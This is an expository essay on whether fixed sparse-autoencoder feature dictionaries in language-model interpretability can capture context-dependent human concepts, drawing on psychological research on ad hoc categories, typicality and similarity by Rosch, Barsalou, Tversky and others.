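# Can a fixed dictionary of features capture human concepts that change with context?

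## Features, dictionaries and what "fixed" means

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained AI model. For language models, much of this work relies on a feature dictionary, which is a long list of directions learned from a large sample of the model's internal states. Researchers can approximately rebuild any later state as a weighted sum of a few entries. One entry might respond to mathematics, another to misspelled words. Psychologists have found that people's concepts change with context. Someone clearing out a house can make up the category "things to sell at a garage sale" as they go, and people's judgements of what is similar or typical also vary with the situation. Whether a fixed dictionary can capture such concepts depends a good deal on what exactly is fixed and on what counts as capturing a concept.

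### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's main AI assistants, each layer has two parts that do different jobs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention carries information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, so the list after layer ten is the starting list plus everything the ten layers added.

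An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. The activation for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the activation for "bank" in a sentence about a loan, because attention has brought in information from the earlier words. The activation therefore contains some context before anyone analyses it.

### Concepts, categories and typicality

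A category, such as birds or furniture, is a set of things that people treat alike for some purpose. A concept is what a person or a model uses to group things and draw inferences about them. For example, most people who learn that an unfamiliar animal is a bird expect it to lay eggs. A member's typicality is how good an example of its category it is. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, so an account of the concept has to capture which birds are more typical as well as which animals are birds.

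Interpretability researchers use the word "concept" more loosely. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), treats a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent, such as words starting with "anti-" or the names of capital cities. Barez and colleagues don't require that humans understand a concept. They define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across contexts. They point out that a reader may need the whole sentence to know which kind of bank it mentions, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same wherever it appears. This definition is workable, but it assumes that context selects a concept and hardly alters it, which psychologists treat as an empirical question.

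"Feature" also has two uses. In psychology, a feature is a property, such as having wings, that people use to compare or classify objects. In interpretability, it is a property that a model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space.

### More features than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for a concept, adding its direction to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards that concept. Projecting the activation onto the direction (multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and summing the results) should measure how strongly the concept is present.

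The idea comes from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the history from there in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, and caution that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on early analogy tests like this but under 30% on a larger one. The hypothesis owes its current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Lee and colleagues count two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which cited the hypothesis to justify their choice of method rather than testing it.

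The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a model uses, and there is evidence against it, such as several language models arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to specify the model, layer, feature and set of inputs. One of their examples, a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a model trained on records of the board game Othello, shows why this is needed. Nanda's team tried to read the colour of the stones from the model's activations with a weighted sum, but accuracy was only 62 to 75%. It reached 99% when they instead read whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This linear property depends on context, since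 the same black stone changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes.

A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more features than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

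Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The five directions in that pentagon have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere with one another. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the activation is the point (1, 0), and its projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The two values of 0.31 are interference, which makes features 2 and 5 appear weakly active even though they are off. Subtracting 0.4 from every projection and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3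 are both on at strength 1, the activation is (0.19, 0.59), the same point that feature 2 would produce on its own at strength 0.62, so it is impossible to tell from the activation which of the two happened.

So superposition works when few features are active at once. Real models also have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, frequent and important features tend to get directions with less interference, while rare ones share directions. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Even without superposition, neurons can respond to unrelated things and dictionary methods can return interpretable features.

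### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to work back from the sums to the directions. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing took up this problem, sparse dictionary learning, in the 1990s. The tool that carried it over to language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes

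z = σ(W_e x + b)

Here W_e is a matrix with m rows, where m is usually much larger than d, b is a list of m offsets, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. The result z is the code: m numbers, mostly zero, which give the strength of each feature in this one activation. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz

The matrix D has m columns, and each column is a direction in activation space. These columns are the feature dictionary. (Many versions, Bricken and colleagues' among them, also subtract a constant list from x at the start and add it back at the end.) Training adjusts W_e, b and D to make the following quantity small, on average, over a huge sample of activations:

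‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that favours sparse codes, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Small changes to the weights do not change the number of active features, so penalising that number directly, though more natural, would provide no gradient for training. Researchers also usually hold the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns.

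The pentagon's clean-up step, which subtracts 0.4 and cuts off at zero, is a simple encoder. The ambiguous point can be rebuilt perfectly from features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, or from feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 0.62λ for the second, so it favours feature 2 whatever the model was representing.

Because the penalty grows with feature strength, it also tends to make active features weaker than they should be. The TopK variant, which Barez and colleagues credit to Leo Gao and colleagues, avoids this. It computes a = W_e x + b, keeps the k largest entries of a unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Each code then has at most k active features, so the penalty on strength is no longer needed.

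Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a small model with one layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features closely. Dictionaries have since grown, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual size as 100,000 to 10 million features per model.

### How a feature gets its label

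Training returns numbered columns without names. To name one, a researcher collects the texts on which the feature is most strongly active and looks for what they share. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how this process goes wrong, describes a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would be named mathematics, and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which would be named typos. With millions of features nobody can do this by hand, so a language model usually reads the top examples and writes the description. A scoring step then checks how well the description predicts when the feature is active in other text.

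*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* points out that many features may fit the same description, so a description can be accurate and score well without identifying the feature. The label also starts from the strongest activations in one body of text, so a feature called "mathematics" may be weakly active in many passages that weren't used to name it.

### Four things that can stay fixed

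Critics who call a dictionary "fixed" may mean any of four things, two of which are facts about how an SAE works.

In one sense, "fixed" means that the list of features in D does not change after training. The SAE reconstructs every activation, whether from a poem or a tax form, using the same columns. This applies to a single trained SAE; Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that training again from a different random start can return a very different list. Even with a fixed list, descriptions can vary, because the SAE computes a new code for every token and a few dozen active entries out of 100,000 can combine in a vast number of ways.

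The rule that switches features on is also fixed by construction. The encoder takes one activation at a time, a point made explicitly in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which applies SAEs to robot controllers. Under TopK, whether a feature switches on depends on how strong the other features are, but only those in the same activation. The usual training objective goes further and treats the codes of successive tokens as independent, according to *Priors in Time* (2025). The rule can still respond to context, but only through whatever trace of the earlier text the model has left in x.

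The equations guarantee that column 4,012 points the same way in every context, but not that it always stands for the same thing. Users of SAEs assume that it does whenever they take a label from one set of texts and apply it to new ones. Elhage and colleagues included a version of this assumption in their account of features under the name decomposability. It holds that the meaning of a feature should not depend on the values of the other features, and they considered it the most important property of all.

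Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect in every context. Working with the language model Gemma-2-2B and three kinds of SAE, they removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. A feature with one constant effect would shift the scores in the same direction each time. Among features chosen for their part in recalling which country a city is in, and active in enough contexts to judge, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did so. A feature's effect could vary even if what it detects does not, because later layers process the change together with the rest of the sentence. Removing a "France" feature could raise the score of "Japan" in one prompt and of "Spanish" in another, though the feature stood for France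 in both. A feature that helps with copying may do the same job every time and still raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. The result therefore leaves room for fixed meaning if a feature's meaning is what it detects, but mostly rules it out if its meaning is its effect on the output.

The fourth candidate is the set of relations between concepts. Any two columns of D have an angle between them, and researchers use closeness of direction, as *DECODE* describes, to study how features are related. A fixed dictionary fixes these angles. But no property of the SAE can establish that the angles match the relations among the model's own concepts, or that those relations stay the same across contexts, because these are claims about the model. For example, two features with a wide angle between them might always be active together in cookery texts and never in legal ones.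 This relation would appear in the codes but not in the dictionary.

### What it takes to capture a concept

The word "capture" is just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, a dictionary captures a concept if someone can decode the concept from the dictionary's codes. Decoding requires a readout, which is a rule (often a weighted sum) that turns a code or an activation into a judgement such as "this is a bird". The readout may use hundreds of features, and a different judgement may need different weights.

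Under a stricter definition, a dictionary captures a concept only if it contains the concept as one feature with one label. A concept can be decodable without meeting this definition. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a readout that uses two coordinates can tell Tuesday from Friday, but no single direction represents the day of the week.

The third sense concerns the model's own computation. Lee and colleagues distinguish between information being present in an activation and the model using it to produce its output, and they argue that a successful readout shows only that the information is present. Evidence that the model uses it has to come from changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as it should. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the same standard to human concepts, requiring a feature to play the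 concept's functional role as well as be active at the right moments. In designing early SAEs, Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple one-pass encoder, partly because a more powerful search might recover features from an activation that the model itself cannot.

A category can be decodable from a dictionary's features without having its own entry. For example, a dictionary might have entries for small objects, used goods and low prices, and a readout that takes a weighted sum of the three might pick out things to sell at a garage sale quite well. Neither the dictionary nor the readout can show whether the model itself ever computes that sum when a prompt mentions a garage sale.

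## Categories people build for a goal, and how stable ordinary ones are

### Family resemblance

In the 1970s, the leading explanation of typicality did not involve context. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that a member of a category is more typical the more attributes it shares with other members. They took the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things we call by one word, such as games, need not all have a property in common, as long as each shares properties with some of the others.

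To test this, they used six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each had 20 items, ranging from obvious members to doubtful ones. The furniture list, for instance, began with chair and ended with telephone. They gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to list its attributes, and 20 students described each item. An attribute scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. If 12 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, "has wheels" would add 12 to each of those vehicles' scores. The items' ranking on this score closely matched their ranking on typicality ratings from an earlier study, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

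Rosch and Mervis found that hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and zero. They thought this might be why people insist that all members of a category share something even when they can't name it, since the typical members that come to mind do share a lot.

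If this were a complete account, a fixed list of properties would work very well. To score a new item, one would add up its properties, each weighted by how common it is in the category, which is roughly how a readout uses a dictionary's features. Rosch and Mervis conceded that separate attributes might be "an analytic myth", since an attribute's surroundings may always affect how people perceive it, but they showed that they could predict typicality well without taking this into account.

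Categories that people make up for a purpose are harder to explain this way. The things someone would take from a burning house might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have little in common, and the dog is far more like other mammals, most of which aren't in the category, than like a stereo or a blanket. Because the members resemble each other so little, one might expect them all to be equally good examples of the category.

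### Barsalou's experiments

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) defined ad hoc categories as sets that most people don't usually think of and that cut across properties that tend to occur together in the world, such as feathers, flight and nest-building. He expected people to remember these categories poorly but still to show typicality gradients, judging some members more typical than others. He believed that people judge typicality by comparing an item with their concept of the category, which they can do even if they formed the concept only a minute earlier.

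In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates read short stories about people with goals. In one, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia and knows he will be dead within a week if he stays in Las Vegas. The students then saw the name of a category ("ways to escape being killed by the Mafia") and six items. They circled the items that belonged and ranked all six from best example to worst. Across eight such categories, agreement on the rankings averaged 0.87, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means everyone gave the same order. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since anyone would rank moving to the mountains of Mexico above staying in Las Vegas. But students also agreed to some extent on the order of the clear members alone (0.54) and the clear non-members alone (0.37). The categories also had unclear boundaries. Barsalou had included eight items that he thought were borderline, such as moving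 to Reno, and the students were divided on whether five of them belonged.

The second experiment compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as birds, fruit and tools. Twenty students wrote down the first four examples that came to mind for each. Together they produced about 20 different examples per common category and 37 per ad hoc category. On average, 84% of students gave the most popular answer for a common category, against 56% for an ad hoc one. Barsalou then picked six examples from each category, from popular to rare, and 24 other students judged how typical they were, half by rating them and half by ranking them. This time there was no clear difference between the two kinds of category in how well students agreed. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.50 for common categories and 0.56 for ad hoc ones, and agreement on rankings was 0.57 and 0.54.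 The ratings for ad hoc categories were also at least as spread out as those for common ones.

With nine categories of each kind, the study could have missed a modest difference, but nothing in the figures suggests that the ad hoc gradients were weaker. The choice of categories is a bigger concern, because "things that have a smell" and "things that can float" are each defined by a single property and serve no obvious goal. Barsalou picked his categories by intuition, and he claimed only that some ad hoc categories have gradients. Unexpectedly, people see degrees of typicality even in the simple categories, where membership follows a strict rule, for example between a basketball and a sailboat, which floats more often.

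In the third experiment, three groups of 12 students learned 48 words in 12 clusters of four. One group's clusters came from common categories and another's from ad hoc categories, and each of these clusters followed its category's name. The third group's clusters were random (grease, spider, admiral, copper). Barsalou matched the three lists for how common the words were and how easy they were to picture. Students later recalled 58% of the words from common categories, 42% from ad hoc categories and 33% from random clusters, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

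Barsalou also counted the clusters from which a student remembered at least one word. The average was 9.42 for common categories and 7.33 for both ad hoc categories and random clusters, so having a name for an ad hoc category did not make students more likely to remember any of its words. When they did remember at least one, they recalled an average of 2.72 of the category's four words, compared with 2.15 for a random cluster and 2.94 for a common category. When Barsalou supplied the category names as reminders, students in the ad hoc group remembered at least one word from an average of 10.75 of their 12 categories.

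In the last experiment, 24 students had to work out what four items had in common. This is easy for apple, orange, banana and peach, but hard for a garage sale, going to school, getting rich and getting involved in local politics. Half the students first read a story that set up the goal without naming the category. For the second set, the story was about a man who had moved to California and had no friends. For ad hoc sets like this one, students rated the ease of finding a label at 6.33 out of 7 with the story and 4.29 without it. The 12 labels for a set reduced to about two different ideas with the story and almost six without. Common categories were easy either way, but their labels varied slightly more with a story, because people wrote things like "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit". Barsalou took this as a sign that people often tailor even ordinary categories to the occasion.

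Labelling a dictionary feature from its strongest examples is a similar task. If the analogy holds, labels should be least reliable for features that track a goal. But unlike the students without a story, the labeller sees whole passages, which may mention the goal.

### Typicality without resemblance

If the members of an ad hoc category don't resemble one another, something other than resemblance must make some of them more typical than others. In two studies for his doctoral thesis, Barsalou had found no relation between family resemblance and typicality in these categories. Typicality depended instead on the goal. Among "things not to eat on a diet", for instance, items with more calories were more typical. He suggested that the concept contains only the properties relevant to the goal, and that all the others in effect get a weight of zero.

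In 1985 Barsalou ran a broader test of four possible predictors of an item's typicality: its similarity to other members, its closeness to an ideal (such as zero calories for things to eat on a diet), its familiarity, and how often people had met it as a member of that category. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that similarity to other members was the best predictor for common categories, nearly all of which were categories of objects. For goal-derived categories, closeness to the ideal and frequency as a member did much better. (Barsalou's term "goal-derived" covers both made-up categories and familiar ones, such as the things a regular camper packs.) An ideal is different from an average, since few foods, if any, have no calories. Ideals also matter in common categories. For example, people's judgements of how typical a vegetable is partly follow how nutritious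 it is.

A later experiment by Barsalou kept the items the same and changed only the name of the category. Participants studied two groups of imaginary people, each described by how often they did five things, such as jogging, reading the newspaper or writing poetry. One could tell the groups apart equally well by overall resemblance or by a single activity. Participants who believed that the groups were physical education teachers and current events teachers judged typicality by how often a person jogged or read the newspaper. Others, who believed that they were "Q programmers" and "Z programmers", went by overall resemblance. Scott objects that the first set of participants already had concepts of such teachers, and that jogging may have been the only activity on the list that seemed relevant to them. That is a fair criticism if the experiment was meant to show a single concept changing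 its structure, but the experiment still shows that people can judge typicality differently from the same descriptions, depending on what they think the category is.

People also need a way to find members of a category they have never used before. Barsalou proposed that they go through a familiar category and test each item. Someone who wants a restaurant to watch the sunset in might think of the local Indian and seafood restaurants and check each for large windows and a view to the west. People can form the concept by adding a property to an old one (a desk with a large surface) or by combining properties they already know, such as being flammable and being near a heater. With repeated use, the category stops being ad hoc. Barsalou and Brian Ross tested this by unexpectedly asking people to estimate how many members of each category they had just seen. People did this well for common categories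 but at first could not do it for ad hoc ones. After a week of repeated use, they were equally good at both.

These examples are fairly encouraging for a fixed list of features, because most of the properties in them are familiar and only the selection is new. But a dictionary with entries for calories, windows and flammability would not explain how a goal makes particular properties relevant. Barsalou considered that perhaps one of the hardest problems in the area, and thought the answer would have to come from a theory of problem solving.

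### How steady are ordinary categories?

Ordinary categories such as furniture can shift too, as made-up ones do. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, and then to repeat the task in a second session. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

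A category can have a blurred boundary even if the concept itself is stable. Hampton reanalysed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of people saying an item belonged to a category rose with its typicality along a threshold curve, with some systematic deviations. He attributed these partly to typicality ratings that reflected how unfamiliar an item was, or associations irrelevant to membership. We would expect such a curve if people's sense of how similar bookends are to furniture stayed the same, but the similarity they required for membership varied slightly from day to day.

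Roth and Shoben changed the context on purpose. In 1983 they gave people sentences such as one about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their mid-morning break, and asked how well various drinks fitted their idea of the beverage in the sentence. According to Scott, coffee and tea, which are not especially typical beverages when there is no context, became much more typical. Reading times changed too. People took longer to read about a duck if an earlier sentence had put the bird on a telephone wire than if it had only said that someone watched the bird all day. Typical members of a category were quicker to read than atypical ones only when the context was neutral. Barsalou obtained a similar shift by changing the point of view. American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American perspective, and swans and peacocks as highly typical from a Chinese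 one. (This says what those students believed about China, and nothing about how Chinese people rate birds.)

The two sides argue most over figures from a 1987 chapter by Barsalou, which Scott describes. Eleanor Rosch had reported that people agreed about typicality, with correlations above 0.90. But she had split her participants into two groups and correlated the groups' average ratings, and averages become steadier as groups grow. Barsalou instead correlated the ratings of every pair of individuals. Across 20 groups, the mean correlation was between 0.30 and 0.60. He also had people rate the same items twice, from an hour to a month apart. For every delay longer than an hour, people's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80 on average. Barsalou concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory were an "analytic fiction".

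Rosch's figures and Barsalou's are compatible. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With an average correlation between individuals of r = 0.23, the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of 31 is 0.90. Group averages can therefore correlate strongly even when individuals agree only very modestly. The high correlation shows that people share a tendency, but it is very little evidence about whether they share a concept.

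Scott thinks Barsalou made too much of his own results. In most studies of typicality, people rate a whole list of items on one page, so they could be using the list to work out what the category is supposed to mean. Scott had 31 students rate 200 items one at a time on a screen, with ten categories shuffled together, and compared them with 32 students who had rated four of the categories from lists in a booklet. For those four categories, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. For the other six, the averages correlated at 0.81 to 0.97 with those Rosch published in 1975. Scott concluded that people retrieve an invariant concept when they see a category's name.

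The experiment resolves the worry about lists. But the high correlations are again between group averages. Agreement between individuals was much lower. For most categories it fell within the range Barsalou had found, though it was higher for a few, such as clothing (0.70). For monsters, the category with the least agreement, two students' ratings correlated at 0.24 in one group and 0.22 in the other, while the averages correlated at 0.91, about what the formula gives. Scott also changed only which items came before and after. He didn't give his students a goal, a story or another person's point of view to take, which are the kinds of context for which there was evidence of change.

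Both sides read too much into the retest correlation of 0.80. Suppose that a person's concept never changes but each rating includes some random error, because it is hard to choose between a 4 and a 5. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the true differences between items, the two sets of ratings will correlate at 0.80. A concept that people rebuild on each occasion, mostly from the same knowledge, could produce the same correlation. Scott points to two details that favour random error. Most of the changes were to items in the middle of the scale, where ratings can move in both directions, and people were more consistent when they ranked items than when they rated them. But people also changed their answers about middling items in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, which asked yes-or-no questions, so imprecise use of a rating scale can't explain those changes. Explaining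 them requires something like Hampton's curve, with a threshold that moves.

For comparison, Scott cites studies by Francis Bellezza in which people did the same task twice, a week apart. The overlap between a person's two lists was 0.69 when they listed members of a category and about 0.50 when they listed the properties of a thing. Between different people, the overlap was 0.44 for members and 0.20 for properties. People are clearly more consistent when they judge items in front of them than when they have to produce their own. Scott reads this as a sign of a fixed underlying structure, but it could equally mean that seeing the items leaves people with less to remember. The low figures for properties complicate any comparison between human concepts and a dictionary of features, because two people asked for the features of a piano will give rather different lists.

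### Is anything retrieved unchanged?

In 2015 Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan argued that all concepts are ad hoc, even those of birds and chairs, and that a concept exists only while someone is using it. Hernández-Conde (2017) explains their reasoning in *Ciclo de vida de un concepto en el marco de la cognición*. They extend Wittgenstein's point about games to every concept. If nothing is common to all the occasions on which we apply a concept, they argue, it has no core to separate from its periphery. In their view, concepts look stable because different uses happen to overlap. The concept a person forms on a given occasion depends on what their brain was already doing, on their physical and social surroundings, and on a lifetime of experience with a particular language, culture and body.

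The philosopher Edouard Machery holds that a concept is a body of knowledge in long-term memory that people retrieve by default, whatever the context. According to Hernández-Conde, defenders of stable concepts usually argue that someone who learns a new fact about dogs needs a lasting concept of a dog to attach it to, and that two people talking about dogs need roughly the same concept to understand each other. Casasanto and Lupyan reply that there is no neutral context in which a default could operate. They cite evidence that people's surroundings affect how they understand words, their position in space and time affects how they think, and their posture and movements affect what they remember.

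That evidence shows that context always has some influence, but part of a concept could still stay the same across contexts. Barsalou's own early work allowed for this. He distinguished properties that come to mind whenever people think of a thing from properties that come to mind only in the right setting. For example, "basketball" always brings to mind "round", but it brings to mind "floats" only when the context involves water. The set of properties that always come to mind could be quite small.

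Barsalou's 1983 data are a problem for the more extreme version of Casasanto and Lupyan's claim. If people put together "fruit" and "plunder taken by conquerors" in the same way each time, it is hard to see why "fruit" should be so much easier to find in memory. Casasanto and Lupyan can answer that practice makes some constructions easier, which fits the effect of a week's use. But practice has to leave something behind that persists between uses. Hernández-Conde raises the related objection that Casasanto and Lupyan say a lot about how people use concepts but very little about what is stored to make that use possible.

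The sentence about the secretaries is more of a problem for Machery. Defenders of stable concepts can reply, as Scott does, that people had stopped rating beverages and were rating a new concept, something like "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", while their concept of a beverage stayed the same. This may be true, but most uses of a word come with a context, so a stable concept that people swap for another whenever there is a context explains rather few of their judgements. The reply also makes it hard to test the claim that concepts are stable, because any change in typicality can count as a switch to a different concept.

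Hernández-Conde proposes to keep both ideas by separating what people store from what they use. In his view, people store the location of a prototype in a space whose dimensions are properties such as colour and shape. They use the result of comparing an object with every prototype that is relevant at the time. In his example, lemons are at (2, 1.5) and limes at (3.5, 1.75), where the first number represents colour and the second a mixture of texture and shape. A fruit at (3, 1.6) is about 0.5 from the lime and 1.0 from the lemon, so it counts as a lime. In a context where limes aren't relevant, the same fruit counts as a lemon, although neither prototype has moved. Context can also change how people measure distance, how important each concept is and how much weight each dimension gets. Other psychologists have developed formal models of how the weights change.

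This proposal handles ordinary categories well. It explains why students could name "fruit" with or without a story and still wrote "John's favorite fruit" when they had one. It is less convincing for categories people build for a goal, which started the argument. Someone who has never had a house fire has no stored prototype of the things to save from one and must first build it, a step that a theory about stored prototypes doesn't cover. The proposal also risks explaining too much. If storage always explains stability and use always explains change, the proposal fits a retest correlation of 0.80 but would also fit one of 0.50 or 0.95. Testing it would require specifying in advance where the prototypes are and how a given context will affect the comparison.

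This position is still the closest to a feature dictionary. The dimensions and stored points would correspond to things that don't change after training, and context would enter through the comparison, as it can through a readout. If human concepts work this way, being fixed is no objection to a list of features. The remaining questions would be whether the list has the right dimensions and whether anything in the context can set the comparison correctly.

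Barsalou also believes that concepts vary from one use to the next, and argued this in the 1980s, but he prefers not to call them all ad hoc. He keeps that term for categories that serve a goal and cut across the natural clusters of properties, and he treats the variability of concepts in general as a separate phenomenon. Either can occur without the other. For example, a camper's packing list cuts across natural groupings but may be the same each summer. The concept "bird" follows a natural grouping, yet it still shifts with the sentence.

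The wider use of the term has caught on anyway. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026), which introduces a March 2026 special issue of *Language and Cognition*, applies Casasanto and Lupyan's framework to the question of whether language affects thought. In one of the studies, English speakers, who talk about time as long or short, tended to overestimate how long a line had been growing if it grew further. Greek speakers, who talk about time as an amount, tended to overestimate how long a container had been filling if it got fuller. After practicing Greek-style expressions, English speakers made the same mistake as Greek speakers. The predicted effects did not appear in two other studies. Chinese speakers learned to sort smells no better with Chinese-sounding labels than with no labels, and writing from right to left instead of left to right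 had no effect on where people placed the future.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues treat the failures as informative about when language matters. That is reasonable, but if their framework can accommodate both successes and failures, neither gives it much support. They also address Steven Pinker's objection that speakers of different languages only lean toward different answers on a vague task and don't have differently structured minds. They reply that this objection works only if something fixed underlies those tendencies, and Machery disagrees with Casasanto and Lupyan about whether it does. The special issue can't settle that disagreement because its experiments concern the effects of language, and none had people rate the typicality of the same items twice.

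## Two explanations of context effects: reweighted features or new ones

Context could change people's judgements of similarity and typicality in two ways. It may change only how much each property counts, while the list of properties people use stays the same. A readout could follow such changes by weighting a dictionary's entries differently. Context may also lead people to use properties that weren't on their list before. Then no weighting of the original properties would reproduce their judgements, and the new ones would have to be added.

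### Changing the weights

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave reweighting its best-known form. If A and B are the sets of features that belong to objects a and b, his contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a,b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that the objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is. In the simplest version, it adds up the saliences of the set's members. The constants θ, α and β set how much shared and unshared features count. Context can change f and the constants. For instance, someone judging how alike two countries are politically gives their climates a weight of zero.

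The constants explain how people can judge one pair of countries to be both more similar and more different than another pair. Tversky asked 30 people which of two pairs was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. In the first group, 67% said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal. In the second, 70% said that the two Germanys were more different. People knew more about the Germanys, so that pair had more shared features and more unshared ones. If shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference, most people can choose the Germanys for both questions.

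The constants also allow similarity to be asymmetric. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. The model predicts this if China has the more salient features and α is larger than β. The angle between two columns of a dictionary is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this asymmetry, although a readout could.

To study context, Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% of a group of 35 chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway for a second group, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. He proposed that a feature counts for more when it helps to sort the objects at hand into groups, and called this diagnosticity. People tend to group Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but they tend to group Norway with Sweden,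 which leaves Austria with Hungary. Suppose Austria shares one feature with Sweden (being outside the Soviet bloc) and another with Hungary (being in central Europe). If these features have weights of 3 and 2 when Poland is present, Sweden is more like Austria. If the weights change to 1 and 3 when Norway is present, Hungary is more like Austria.

A simpler explanation is vote-splitting. Norway is so like Sweden that it may take votes from it, as a second candidate from the same party would, without anyone changing their mind about how similar Sweden and Austria are. Tversky's figures are consistent with this. Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second group, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first, and a nine-point difference is well within chance for groups of 35. Ellen Evers and Daniël Lakens repeated the study in 2014. According to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry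 in a database of replications, they found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points, roughly half of Tversky's average of 9. When they excluded vote-splitting, the effect was 0.41 points, which was not statistically significant.

So the most famous experiment on reweighting probably doesn't show that context reweights features. Tversky had other evidence that avoids the problem, because people rated the similarity of pairs instead of choosing between them. The pairs were neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Average ratings were higher when a list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. The difference was only just significant, but it fits his account, since being European doesn't distinguish any of the countries on a list of European countries.

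Robert Nosofsky's model of 1986 applies the same idea to properties that come in degrees. Each object is a point with fixed coordinates. For dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as size and brightness, the distance between objects i and j is

d(i,j) = w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …

The w's are attention weights. Because they add up to 1, raising one stretches the space along its dimension and shrinks it along the others. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as e^(−cd), where d is the distance and c sets how steep the drop is. To decide whether an object belongs to a category, the model adds up the object's similarity to every remembered member and compares the total with the totals for rival categories.

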